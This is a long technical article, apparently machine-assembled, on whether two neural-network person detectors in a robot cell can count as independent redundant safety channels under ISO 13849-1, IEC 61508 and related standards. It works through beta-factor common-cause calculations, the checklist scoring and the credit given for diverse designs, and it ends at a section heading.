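# Can two neural person detectors count as redundant safety channels when the same inputs fool both?

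## What does a second detection channel promise?

Machines that can injure people have safety functions, which are control-system actions that protect people, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes near. Where an injury could be severe, designers often give the function two channels, each a complete path from sensor to stop command that can stop the machine on its own. If one channel fails, the other still protects people. Engineers developed this practice with relays, valves and switches, whose parts mostly wear out one at a time. Neural networks connected to cameras can now detect people, and a designer might want to use one in each channel. Whether that pair deserves the same trust as a pair of relays depends on how often both networks miss the same person.

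In one example, a factory robot arm moves castings from a conveyor to a table, and workers enter its cell during the shift to load parts or clear a jam. Two cameras cover the floor around the arm. One feeds detector A and the other feeds detector B, and each detector runs on its own computer. The supplier trained the two networks separately. Each computer controls its own switch in the arm's power circuit, and the arm can move only while both switches are closed, so the robot stops if either detector reports a person in the monitored zone. A demand on the safety function is any occasion when a person is in the zone and the robot has to stop. A miss is a demand on which a detector fails to report the person in time.

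Working cells often respond more gradually than this. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell where a laser scanner supervises an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows proportionally as a worker crosses the warning field, and stops when the worker reaches the protective field. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate from 3D point clouds how much of each zone is occupied. A value above 0.1% stops the robot or, in the outer zone, cuts it to 70% of its normal speed. This monitor worked in a real factory, where people repeatedly approached to load and unload material, but it is an uncertified research prototype.

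It is harder to say how close anyone is to a certified version. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that develops person detection for industry, names both technical and legislative obstacles to using AI in safety-critical settings. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor certified to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level on a scale parallel to the grades described below. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* reports a claim by Sonair, a rival, that no combination of camera and AI offers the certified perception of its ultrasonic sensor, which holds SIL 2. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. If both claims are roughly right, camera-based detection is one grade below what many robot makers want, and adding a second channel is an obvious way to try to raise it.

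### From image to stop command

An image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that training has fixed beforehand, and produces a long list of candidate boxes. Each box comes with its position, its size and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the class "person". Software discards every box whose score lies below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap heavily, since one person tends to produce several. If a remaining box falls inside the monitored zone, the computer opens its switch. (The score looks like a probability, but 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" only if somebody has checked it against real cases.)

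Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A worker standing upright in good light scores 0.97, and the robot stops. The same worker kneeling behind a pallet, with only a shoulder and a helmet in view, scores 0.42, and the software discards the box. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would keep the box, but it would also stop the robot for a jacket on a hook that scores 0.45. These scores are invented, but the problem is general. When some scenes without people score higher than some people, no threshold gets both right. Some misses can't be fixed by any threshold, because the network produces no box near the person, or produces it in the wrong place or too late.

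A miss is far more serious than a false alarm because it leaves the arm moving at working speed toward someone. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) singles out the road equivalent, since a vehicle that fails to detect an object may not brake. A false alarm stops a machine that could have kept running, which interrupts production but hurts no one. Machine safety has long distinguished dangerous failures from safe ones in this way. In a two-channel system, *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) applies the distinction to each channel individually, so a failure that disables one channel counts as dangerous even while the other still works. By analogy, a miss by detector A is a dangerous error even when detector B stops the robot.

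False alarms also affect safety indirectly. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical industry's association, notes that unwanted stoppages give people an incentive to tamper with protective equipment. The either-channel-stops rule adds to these stoppages because the robot halts for the false alarms of both detectors. If each detector causes two needless stops a shift, the pair causes up to four. A plant manager who responds by raising both thresholds gets fewer needless stops but more missed people, and so loses some of the protection the second camera was meant to add.

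### What the Categories require

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer estimates the risk, determines the PL the function needs, and must show that the design reaches it. Sonair states that its PL d sensor has a probability of dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A detector's miss rate counts errors per demand, so it cannot be compared directly with an hourly figure.

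Much of the grade depends on the Category, which describes how the design behaves when part of it fails. The table follows the account of the standard's 2023 edition in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute. MTTFD is the mean time to dangerous failure, a statistical average for a channel's components. It is rated "low" from 3 years and "high" from 30. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that built-in tests detect.

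| Category | Usual structure | Effect of a single fault | MTTFD of each channel | Average DC | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the safety function | Low or better | None required | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | Can disable it, but less often | High | None required | c |
| 2 | One channel plus test equipment | Can disable it until the next test | Low or better | At least 60% | d |
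| 3 | Two channels | Function survives; some faults stay hidden | Low or better | At least 60% | e |
| 4 | Two channels | Function survives; tests find faults in time | High | At least 99% | e |

A single camera with a single detector can generally reach only Category B or Category 2 in this table. Category 1 depends on well-tried components, and Hauke and colleagues explain that microprocessors and similar complex electronics generally do not qualify, because they can fail in too many unpredictable ways. Category B is limited to PL b. In Category 2, separate equipment tests the channel. Those tests must normally run at least a hundred times as often as demands arise, or else run at the moment of the demand and stop the machine before anyone reaches the hazard. But a channel that breaks just after a test offers no protection until the next one.

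Category 3 removes the dependence on timing, because no single fault in any part may disable the safety function. Tests must find the fault at or before the next demand on the function wherever that is reasonably practicable, but undetected faults can still accumulate until the function fails. In Category 4, tests must find each single fault by the next demand, and where they cannot, accumulated undetected faults must not disable the safety function. In practice, considering combinations of two faults is usually enough. Like Category 2, both categories also require measures against common cause failure, in which one cause disables both channels.

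If camera A in the robot cell freezes and keeps sending a picture of an empty floor, detector A keeps reporting that no one is there. When a worker enters, detector B reports her and the robot stops, as Category 3 requires. A simple test that compares successive frames could also detect the frozen picture and stop the robot before anyone walks in. With thorough enough tests of this kind and good enough components, the cell's designers could aim for Category 4.

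The example uses separate computers because redundant software on one set of hardware will generally not survive a hardware fault, as Hauke and colleagues point out. Two networks on one graphics processor would therefore fall short of Category 3, however different the networks were. A second channel can also use a different kind of sensor. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes an orchard robot that looks for high-visibility vests with lidar and for people with a stereo camera, and sends both results to one safety controller. The two-camera cell has less variety, because both its channels depend on visible light and on what a network learned from photographs.

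### A thousand times fewer misses

The attraction of the second detector fits on one line. If each detector misses 1 demand in 1,000, and the misses are independent, then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Over a million demands, one detector would miss about a thousand people, and the pair would miss about one. Making a single network a thousand times more reliable would be a formidable research project, while adding a second camera and network mostly means buying and fitting them. An assessor who accepts multiplying the two miss rates may grant redundancy credit, which means accepting a higher reliability for the pair or requiring less of each detector.

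The full gain depends on the detectors missing people independently. The chance that both miss a person is the chance that A misses, multiplied by the chance that B misses *given that A has missed*. That second factor is the shared-miss fraction, the share of people missed by one detector that the other misses too. If the detectors are independent, it is 1 in 1,000. If it were one half, the pair would miss 1 person in 2,000, so adding the second camera would only halve the misses.

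A network with fixed weights returns the same answer every time it gets the same image, so the chance in its miss probability has to come from the world, such as which worker kneels where and in what light. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) takes this approach, defining the failure probability of a deterministic learned sign detector as the long-run share of wrong responses to randomly drawn images. The same analysis includes a worst case in which the detector fails consistently through a whole sequence of images. A worker who kneels still in a bad spot may be missed in the same way, frame after frame, and each new frame then adds very little chance of detection.

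For relays, the assumption of independence is reasonably well supported. Their reliability figures mostly describe random hardware failures, in which a component ages and fails at an unpredictable time. There is no particular reason for contacts in two different switches to stick in the same minute. The rules for considering faults therefore allow designers to exclude two simultaneous faults with different causes, because they are so unlikely, and deal with common causes separately. Designers usually account for common causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failure rate assumed to come from failures that affect both channels at once.

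Systematic failures, by contrast, follow from a flaw in the specification, the design or, for a neural network, the training, and they recur whenever their trigger recurs. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the way people use the product removes them. Duplicating the hardware may not help. In an example from the 2019 guide by Hauke and colleagues, a single overvoltage in the power supply can defeat both standard industrial controllers in a two-channel system, even if the controllers are of different designs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats software failures as systematic and rejects random-failure measures for software as technically infeasible and unhelpful for finding design flaws. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), however, argues that all machine learning is stochastic, and so subject to random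 errors as well. That seems right about training, where the choice of data and the starting weights involve chance, but the results of those choices are fixed once the supplier has installed the network.

An MTTFD also leaves out most of what matters about a neural detector. It describes how fast the camera and the computer board age, but the network's weights do not wear out. A carelessly built network and an excellent one therefore give their channels the same MTTFD if they run on identical hardware. Before claiming a PL, a designer must also consider systematic failures and software errors. But the requirement that no single fault may disable the function covers only faults, and a detector can miss a person without a fault in the ordinary sense of something having broken.

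Both channels could miss the same person even though no part in either has failed. Suppose a worker in grey overalls crouches in the shadow of the table to pick up a dropped bolt. Both cameras deliver sharp pictures, both computers run correctly, and every built-in test passes. But both detectors score the worker below their thresholds, because both learned mostly from upright people in better light, so neither switch opens. Replacing every component with a new one would not help, because the same two networks would miss the same worker in the same position again. Someone might also cause this deliberately by wearing an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make detectors miss its wearer.

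Assessors disagree about what to call a detector's failure to detect a person. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) sets out the usual reading of the functional safety standard IEC 61508, under which the miss would be a systematic fault, but notes that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), the automotive specification ISO/PAS 21448 treats a detector's misclassification as a functional insufficiency, a performance limit in a system that is working as built. Whichever term applies, the robot keeps moving, and someone still has to find out how often the second detector misses the people the first one missed.

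## How does machinery safety count failures that strike both channels?

Engineers who design two-channel controls have long faced a similar question about hardware: when one channel fails, how often does the other fail from the same cause? If both computers in the robot cell share a cabinet and its fan stops on a hot afternoon, both may overheat within minutes. Hauke and colleagues list heat and strong electromagnetic interference as physical triggers of common cause failure, and flawed circuit design or a programming error in identical software running in both channels as systematic triggers. They say it is almost impossible to calculate exactly how often such failures will happen, especially since designers need the figure before the controls are built. Designers therefore estimate it, usually with the beta factor.

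### Splitting the failure rate

The calculation starts from a channel's dangerous failure rate, λD, which is the number of dangerous failures to expect per hour. If the rate is constant, it is the reciprocal of the MTTFD. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore means one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years. The beta-factor model splits this rate into two parts:

λD = (1 − β) × λD + β × λD

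The (1 − β) term covers failures that leave the other channel working, and the β term covers those in which both channels fail from one cause. With β = 2%, 98 of every 100 dangerous failures of camera A's channel leave camera B's working, and 2 disable both.

With a diagnostic coverage (DC) of 90%, built-in tests detect nine in ten dangerous failures and stop the machine. The rest go undetected, at a rate of λDU = (1 − DC) × λD, which here is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

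Hidden failures with unrelated causes can still disable the pair if one channel fails and the other fails later, before anyone has inspected and renewed the equipment. Call the time between renewals T. A failure at a random moment within T stays hidden for T/2 on average. During that time the other channel has a chance of about λDU × T/2 of failing as well. Either channel may fail first, which doubles the result, so such double failures occur at a rate of

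2 × λDU × λDU × T/2 = λDU² × T.

Only the independent share of each channel's failures belongs in this term. The common failures need a term of their own, and it contains λDU only once because a single event is enough:

PFH ≈ (1 − β)² × λDU² × T + β × λDU

PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and it determines the numerical part of a performance level. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, gives this formula as a simplified version of the calculation in IEC 62061. That machinery standard overlaps with ISO 13849-1 but uses SILs instead of PLs. The table applies the formula over 20 years (175,200 hours) to two channels that each have a λD of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a DC of 90%. Rates are in units of 10⁻⁹ per hour. One of these channels alone would have a PFH of 100 in these units.

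| β | Independent part | Common part | PFH of the pair | Share from common causes | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0% | 57 times |
| 1% | 1.72 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 37% | 37 times |
| 2% | 1.68 | 2.00 | 3.68 | 54% | 27 times |
| 10% | 1.42 | 10.00 | 11.42 | 88% | 9 times |

At β = 2%, common causes account for only one in fifty of each channel's dangerous failures but more than half of the pair's. They account for half of the pair's dangerous failures when β is about 1.7%.

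Better components lower that break-even point. If each channel failed a tenth as often, the common part would shrink tenfold, but the independent part would shrink a hundredfold because it depends on the square of the failure rate. The two parts would then be equal at a β below 0.2%. However good the components are, the common part prevents the pair from being more than 1/β times as reliable as one channel, which is 50 times at β = 2% and 10 times at β = 10%.

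Lundteigen works through a case that nearly reaches this limit. Two contactors (heavy-duty switches) can each cut the power to a circular saw. Each has a λDU of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and β is 10%. The pair's PFH is 5.18 × 10⁻⁸, of which 5 × 10⁻⁸ comes from common-cause failures. Eliminating all independent double failures would therefore reduce the PFH by less than 4%.

Hauke and colleagues judge that a β of 10% or more cancels almost all the advantages of redundancy, while a β of at most 2% keeps common causes at an acceptable level. Their judgment of 10% seems a little harsh for the example in the table, where the pair is still nine times better than a single channel, though that is far less than the 57 times a designer might have counted on.

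### When the tests fail too

The table assumes that the tests also catch nine in ten common failures and stop the machine in time. That may be too generous, because tests in a two-channel system mainly guard against a second failure that occurs while the first is still hidden. Hauke and colleagues report that the standard for electric drives accepts one test a year for PL d in Category 3 where a test would interrupt the machine's work. Such a long interval is tolerable because two unrelated failures in the same year are very unlikely. But when one cause disables both channels in the same minute, there is no time for a test to find the first failure before the second occurs.

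The same cause may also disable the tests. In a typical tested pair each channel monitors the other, as the technical report ISO/TR 13849-3, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), explains. If both channels fail together, nothing may be left to notice. A more cautious calculation would therefore apply β to the whole dangerous failure rate:

PFH ≈ (1 − β)² × λD × λDU × T + β × λD

The part for independent failures changes too. The first failure has to go undetected, but the broken channel can then no longer monitor its partner, so any dangerous failure of the partner counts.

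With a DC of 90%, every rate in the table becomes ten times larger, and the shares stay the same. The pair's PFH is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 2% and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 10%. According to the 2019 guide by Hauke and colleagues, the boundary between PL d and PL e lies at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A higher estimate of β can therefore lower the grade from PL e to PL d, even when every component stays the same.

IEC 61508, from which IEC 62061 descends, handles the problem with two beta factors. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the formulas from part 6 of that standard, in which the common part for a two-channel system is

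βD × λDD × MTTR + β × λDU × (T₁/2 + MRT).

Here λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that tests detect, and βD is the fraction of them that affects both channels. A detected failure counts only until someone restores the system, which takes MTTR on average. An undetected one counts for half the interval T₁ between thorough inspections, plus the repair time MRT. An engineer can therefore give less weight to common-cause failures that the tests detect.

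The result of this formula, a probability of failure on demand, measures only how often the hardware is already broken when a demand occurs. It excludes misses by a working detector, though it seems to have the same unit as a detector's miss rate.

### Eight measures and a pass mark

Someone still has to choose β. Under ISO 13849-1, the designer uses a checklist of eight measures against common cause failure. The table follows Hauke and colleagues' account of the 2023 edition.

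| Measure | Points | What can earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of signal paths | 15 | Separate wiring, circuit boards or cabinets for each channel |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | Programmable electronics in one channel and hard wiring in the other; components from different manufacturers |
| Protection against overload | 15 | Protection from overvoltage, overcurrent, overpressure and overheating |
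| Well-tried components only | 5 | Parts of the kind that Category 1 requires |
| Failure analysis | 5 | A study of how each part can fail, with results that feed into the design |
| Training | 5 | Teaching developers about the causes and effects of common cause failure |
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 | Immunity to interference for electronics; filtration for hydraulic fluid |
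| Protection against other environmental influences | 10 | Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity |

Categories 2, 3 and 4 need at least 65 of the 100 points. Each measure earns either all its points or none, so partly separated wiring earns no points. The designer scores each subsystem separately, because the causes of shared failure can differ between cameras, computers and power switches. A surge filter outside the computer can earn points for a computer that has no surge protection of its own. If a cause cannot arise in a particular design, the designer may claim the full points for protection against it.

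The engineer still has to use some judgement. For example, product standards already require electronics to withstand some interference, but Hauke and colleagues expect the engineer to consider whether that requirement is enough to keep interference from disabling both channels at once. The engineer must also consider foreseeable faults and misuse.

A score of 65 stands for a β of 2%. The simplified procedure uses this value in the chart from which designers read a PL, on the assumption that good design can achieve it without excessive measures. A higher score does not lower the β used in the chart, and a designer with fewer than 65 points cannot use the chart.

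IEC 61508-6 has a finer scale. Its much longer list of countermeasures is grouped by type of cause, and the total score gives a β between 0.5% and 10%. In the example above, raising β from 0.5% to 10% would increase the pair's PFH about fivefold. Lundteigen explains that under IEC 62061 a designer can take β from the standard's own checklist, a data handbook or the manufacturer's documents. A poor score therefore lowers the calculated reliability under IEC 62061 and IEC 61508-6, whereas under ISO 13849-1 it prevents the designer from using the simplified procedure.

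A machine builder could use IEC 62061 (*Safety of machinery*, 2021) to combine two finished camera systems in the robot cell. The standard does not cover the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems, so a supplier who puts a neural network into a safety camera would have to use IEC 61508 and related standards.

### More freedom to choose beta

Since March 2026, ISO/TR 13849-3 has offered designers formulas as an alternative to the chart. The formulas accept values of β other than the fixed 2%, mission times other than 20 years and different rates of testing. They also handle two unequal channels directly, whereas the simplified procedure requires the designer to average the channels' MTTFD values first.

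The formulas and the chart both come from Markov models. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in, such as "both channels working", "A failed and unnoticed" and "both failed", and assigns a constant rate to each move between them. In the calculation Hauke and colleagues describe, the system is certain to start in the working state. Over the 20 years, probability moves gradually into the failed states, and the PFH is the average rate at which demands go unanswered as a result. An independent double failure takes two moves, through an intermediate state, while a common cause failure moves the system straight from working to failed at a rate set by β.

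ISO also excludes soft errors from the channel's failure rate before multiplying by β to get the common part. Soft errors are temporary corruptions of data, such as a flipped bit in memory, that leave the component undamaged. ISO presumably excludes them because a random bit flip in one computer is almost unrelated to failures in the other, so applying β to soft errors would overstate the common part.

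The PFH covers only random hardware failures, and ISO refers designers to separate requirements in ISO 13849-1 for systematic failures. Being able to choose β therefore helps little with two neural networks. Suppose a designer suspects that the two detectors share 30% of their misses and enters β = 30%. The formula would then assume that 30% of hardware failures disable both channels together, and the calculated PFH would get worse even though the shared misses are not hardware failures.

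### Where the 2% comes from

The other numbers in the calculation can have a firmer basis than β. For switches and other parts that wear, Lundteigen derives the failure rate from the number of operating cycles after which 10% of components have failed dangerously. A manufacturer can measure that number on a test bench. Common cause failures are rarer and depend on the installation, so a manufacturer can learn little about them by bench-testing a single switch.

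Hauke and colleagues describe the checklist as a methodical approach based on experience, with no scientific derivation. Experts simplified the longer list in IEC 61508-6 by picking the measures they considered most helpful in machinery. This method is more defensible than it sounds because a PL is a coarse grade. In the example, if the true β were 4% instead of 2%, the pair's PFH would rise by about half, from 3.7 to 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, while PL d covers a tenfold range. An experienced engineer's guess can be off by a factor of two without changing the grade in most designs.

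The argument works only if the initial guess is roughly right, and that guess is based on experience with hardware. In a 1997 version of IEC 61508-6, the title of the annex on the method describes it as a methodology for quantifying "hardware-related common cause failures" (IEC, 1997). Hauke and colleagues treat the PFH as a theoretical measure of a design's quality. They warn that it can't be read as an accident rate because it leaves out systematic failures and other adverse effects.

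Systematic failures may still be the main limit on a very good design. IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3, although IEC 61508 goes up to SIL 4, and Lundteigen suspects that human error is the main reason. At SIL 4, the hardware would have to fail so rarely that mistakes in design and operation could easily cause more failures than the hardware does.

The distinction between hardware and systematic failures is less clear than the formulas suggest, because the triggers that Hauke and colleagues list include a programming error in identical software. Any input that sets off such an error in one channel sets it off in the other too, so β is 100% for those failures, however the channels are wired. A single β cannot describe a channel whose hardware failures are shared 2% of the time and whose software failures are always shared. Extending the method to software would require separate β values for hardware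 and software, plus a software failure rate to multiply by the software β. That rate is hard to obtain because it depends on how often the conditions that trigger each error occur.

If the two channels run different software, the fraction could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A hardware checklist provides no basis for choosing a value in that range.

An established extension of the beta-factor model corrects for the number of channels. In the formulas that the 61508 Association lists, the common part is the same for a system that needs one of two channels to work as for a system that needs two of three. Yet the three-channel system fails if any two of its channels fail together, and there are three such pairs. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, adds a term CMooN for systems that need M out of N channels. Lundteigen notes that designers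 can adapt the machinery formulas to match. This correction would not help the robot cell, which has only one pair of channels.

### Scoring the robot cell

Suppose the two-camera cell is scored on the checklist, and its builder is competent and careful about hardware. Each camera has its own cable in its own conduit, and each computer has its own cabinet, so the cell gets the 15 points for separation. Both power supplies have surge protection, and each computer shuts down safely if it overheats, so the cell gets another 15 for overload protection, for a total of 30.

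The cell handles castings, so it has dust and large motors nearby. The builder chooses sealed housings and has a laboratory confirm that the cameras and computers withstand strong electromagnetic interference. These measures earn 25 points, for a total of 55. All the equipment is also rated, with a margin, for the hall's temperatures, vibration and humidity, which adds 10 points.

The total is now 65, exactly the pass mark, and the builder has not yet claimed any points for diversity, analysis or training. Nobody has asked what either network learned. The supplier could install a copy of detector A's network in channel B, so that both detectors gave identical answers to identical images, and the design would still score 65 and pass the common-cause requirement. Other clauses of the standard deal with software.

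The builder can earn 5 more points by sending the development team on a course about common cause failure, and another 5 by carrying out a failure analysis. During the analysis, somebody might raise the case of a worker in grey overalls crouching in shadow. But a failure analysis normally goes through the parts one by one, which suits a cracked lens or a frozen picture far better than a gap in the training photographs. An analysis that left out the worker would probably earn the same 5 points. The builder cannot claim the 5 points for well-tried components, because complex electronics generally do not qualify.

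Hauke and colleagues accept components from different manufacturers as an example of diversity, which is worth 20 points, provided that they are not essentially the same product under two brand names. If the builder bought camera B from a competitor of camera A's maker, the camera subsystem could claim all 20 points and reach 95. Different cameras may well avoid a shared manufacturing defect, but they do little to help the system detect the crouching worker if both networks learned from the same photographs. Whether separate training would count as a different design depends on how an assessor reads rules written for conventional software.

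After going through the eight measures, Hauke and colleagues warn that systematic causes, such as a sensor's limited ability to detect, can also contribute to common cause failure. In such cases, they say, the designer must also respect the limits of use in the manufacturer's instructions and in the relevant product standards, including those for equipment that detects people. This is sensible advice that protects against known weaknesses. If the instructions exclude dim light, for instance, the builder has to install lamps. But it does not protect against weaknesses the manufacturer has not found, and it does not change the score or the 2%.

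An assessor might still be tempted to carry the 2% over from broken hardware to missed people. The same arithmetic works per demand. If each detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and 2% of those misses have a common cause while the rest are independent, the pair misses

0.02 × 1/1,000 + 0.98² × 1/1,000,000,

or about 21 people in a million, compared with 1 in a million under full independence. The cell could score 65 points whichever figure was true.

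## What credit do the standards give for two different designs?

A second channel can lower the calculated failure rate of the hardware. It can also earn credit toward the requirements for avoiding design flaws, which don't use a failure rate. Nobody can measure on a test bench how often a programmer will misunderstand a specification, so the standards set grades for how carefully each channel must be developed. Higher grades require more reviews, analyses and tests. If the two channels have different designs, a flaw in one may leave the other working, so the standards allow a somewhat lower grade for each.

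Suppose the robot cell needs PL d. Good components and a β of 2% may give it a PFH well within the range for that level. The builder must still show that the supplier developed each detector's software with the care PL d requires, or explain why less care is enough.

### One step up for two designs

IEC 61508 expresses this care as systematic capability, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4 that matches the four SILs. If a sensor is rated SC 2, its development gives enough confidence against design flaws for use in a SIL 2 function. Under Part 2 of the standard, two elements that each have capability SC N may together count as SC N+1 if they are sufficiently independent and a flaw in one makes the safety function fail only in combination with a flaw in the other.

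Two SC 1 sensors could therefore serve in a SIL 2 function, at least as far as design flaws are concerned. SIL 2 corresponds to PL d, so the rule would matter to anyone with a camera sensor certified to SIL 1, like the one Invanta announced. But two copies of the same sensor would almost certainly not qualify, because they share every software flaw.

A designer can take this step only once, so four SC 1 sensors cannot be combined to reach SC 3. This credit is far more cautious than multiplying miss rates. The hourly failure limits for neighbouring SILs differ by a factor of ten. If a step in systematic capability were worth about the same (a loose reading, since it is not a probability), a second design would make the pair ten times better, whereas multiplying two miss rates of 1 in 1,000 made it a thousand times better.

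To show sufficient independence, the designer must analyse common cause failures and show that interference between the two elements, or between the elements and their environment, is unlikely enough for the SIL in question. The rule sets no numerical limit on that likelihood. Low sun that dazzles both cameras is clearly interference from the environment. It is less clear whether a worker in grey overalls crouching in a shadow counts, but an analysis that left her out would miss the most obvious way for both networks to fail together.

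The condition about two flaws offers less protection than it seems to. Each network has its own weights, so when both miss the crouching worker, A has one flaw and B has another. Under a literal reading of the rule, the function has failed only through a combination of flaws, as required, even though a single scene triggered both and a single gap in the training photographs may have caused both. The case for the extra step therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence of independence.

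### Fewer software measures for diverse channels

ISO 13849-1 has a similar provision for software. As Hauke and colleagues explain in their 2019 guide, the 2015 edition let developers of embedded software for PL e follow the requirements for PL d if the software in the two channels differed in code, design and even specification. The hardware could be identical. Otherwise, the standard referred them to the more complex requirements of IEC 61508-3.

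The 2023 edition extends this relief to lower grades. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an article from the German accident insurers' association, describes a new Annex N that sorts software measures into four cases, for PL a or b, PL c, PL d and PL e. A developer can apply the measures for the next lower case if the software runs in diverse functional channels of Category 3 or 4, or in the test channel of Category 2. This reduces the work on the software but does not change the PL of the safety function. The annex is informative, so it adds guidance, not requirements.

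If the two detectors counted as diverse, the builder of the robot cell could therefore aim for PL d with software measures meant for PL c. Under the 2015 edition, Hauke and colleagues recommended reducing the requirement from PL d to PL c only for application software, and only where the other channel used a different technology, such as hydraulics. They inferred this reduction from the combination rule in IEC 61508-2.

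The measures that the relief would remove are mostly ordinary good programming practice. For PL c, programmers may write the specification themselves and have colleagues review it. For PL d and PL e, somebody should also trace how data and control pass through the code, and the finished software needs an extended functional test. Tracing the data through a neural network can confirm that numbers move correctly from layer to layer, but it cannot show that the weights respond poorly to crouching people. An extended functional test might show this if it included a person crouching in the shadow of the table. So the relief would mostly remove measures that do little to find shared misses, but it would also remove the extended test, which might find some.

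None of these measures was written for neural networks. ISO states in the software clause of the 2023 edition that AI can be used in safety-related controls, but that the clause "does not address additional specific requirements necessary for AI technology". In a June 2023 talk, the machinery safety consultant Doug Nix objected that this allows machine learning without offering guidance or requirements for validating it. The criticism seems fair, because an assessor judging whether two networks are diverse has to reason by analogy with rules for programs written by people.

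### Are two trained networks different designs?

The closest analogy may be bought-in components whose embedded software the machine builder cannot inspect. The 2015 edition allowed two such components at PL c or PL d, without evidence about their software, if they used diverse technologies. Hauke and colleagues accept two different operating systems as diverse. They also accept processors with different cores, on the assumption that programmers wrote the software in different development environments. But they do not normally accept two products of the same kind from different manufacturers without more information about the software, because both manufacturers may have used the same software components. This is stricter than the checklist for common cause failure, where different manufacturers can earn the points for diversity. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition also accepts different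 designs at PL c and PL d, which could make it easier to argue for two networks.

Different brand names reveal even less about neural detectors. Developers often start from a network that somebody else has already trained on a large public collection of photographs, and then adjust it with pictures of their own. Two competing suppliers could easily start from the same one. In the robot cell a single supplier trained both detectors, so they could have much more in common:

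| Shared item | How it may come to be shared | Possible effect on the crouching worker |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Both detectors must report "any person in the zone", with no list of postures | Nobody makes a point of covering crouching people |
| Training photographs | Both sets come from the same factory halls | Neither network sees many people crouching in shadow |
| Labels | One company outlines the people in all the pictures | If its staff skip people who are mostly hidden, both networks learn to ignore them |
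| Pre-trained weights | Both networks start from the same public model | Both inherit a preference for upright people |
| Toolchain | The same software shrinks every image and adjusts its brightness | Both lose the same detail in dark corners |
| Team | The same engineers choose the thresholds and test scenes | A posture they forget is missing from both tests |

The rows on photographs and labels may matter most. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from Fraunhofer IKS, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues point out that machine learning is most useful where no exact specification is possible. Nobody can fully describe what a person looks like, so the training data serve as the specification. On this view, two networks trained on the same photographs have the same specification, even if their layers are quite different, and so would not meet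 the 2015 condition that even the specification must differ.

The condition about different code is easier to satisfy, but meeting it shows little about what the networks have learned, because most of the code that runs a network is general-purpose arithmetic. An assessor who compared only source code would call two networks diverse if their code differed, even if they had learned from the same photographs, and would reject two networks that shared all their code but had learned from entirely different photographs.

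A supplier could reply that conventional diverse programs also share a top-level requirement, such as "stop when someone enters", and that nobody holds this against them. The supplier could add that two networks trained on the same photographs may still behave differently, because training begins from random weights and the networks may have different structures. Both points are reasonable, but the second is about how the networks behave, and the supplier can't establish that just by describing how they were built.

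### Documents written for AI

Several newer documents deal with AI directly, but none quantifies the credit for using two networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The robot cell belongs to the first group. The possible architectural measures in the report include redundancy, model ensembles and diversity, but because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements.

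The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series may go further. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute belongs to the working group, call it the most promising upcoming standard but write that it is still under development and cannot be applied yet. Their white paper is fairly recent, since it cites a robot standard from 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to road vehicles, but machinery developers have begun to borrow from it. Under this document, developers define safety requirements, collect data, choose a model, evaluate it and correct its weaknesses, repeating these steps until they have enough evidence. They may also combine several models. The document also treats independence as a property of data sets. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology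 in Sweden, builds on this with a list of signs that data sets may not be independent, including the same camera position, the same lighting and the same person creating all the data. The thesis suggests using different data sources, sensors, vendors and collection methods.

Their list is meant to keep training data separate from test data. An assessor could also use it to compare the training data of detectors A and B, and would learn more from that than from comparing code.

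IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that protect people, including systems that combine several of them. Kurzidem and colleagues used it to assign a performance level to their learned detector. They conclude that the machinery documents mainly require AI to meet the same standards as conventional software and contain little advice on suitable models, metrics or ways to reduce errors.

### Three projects

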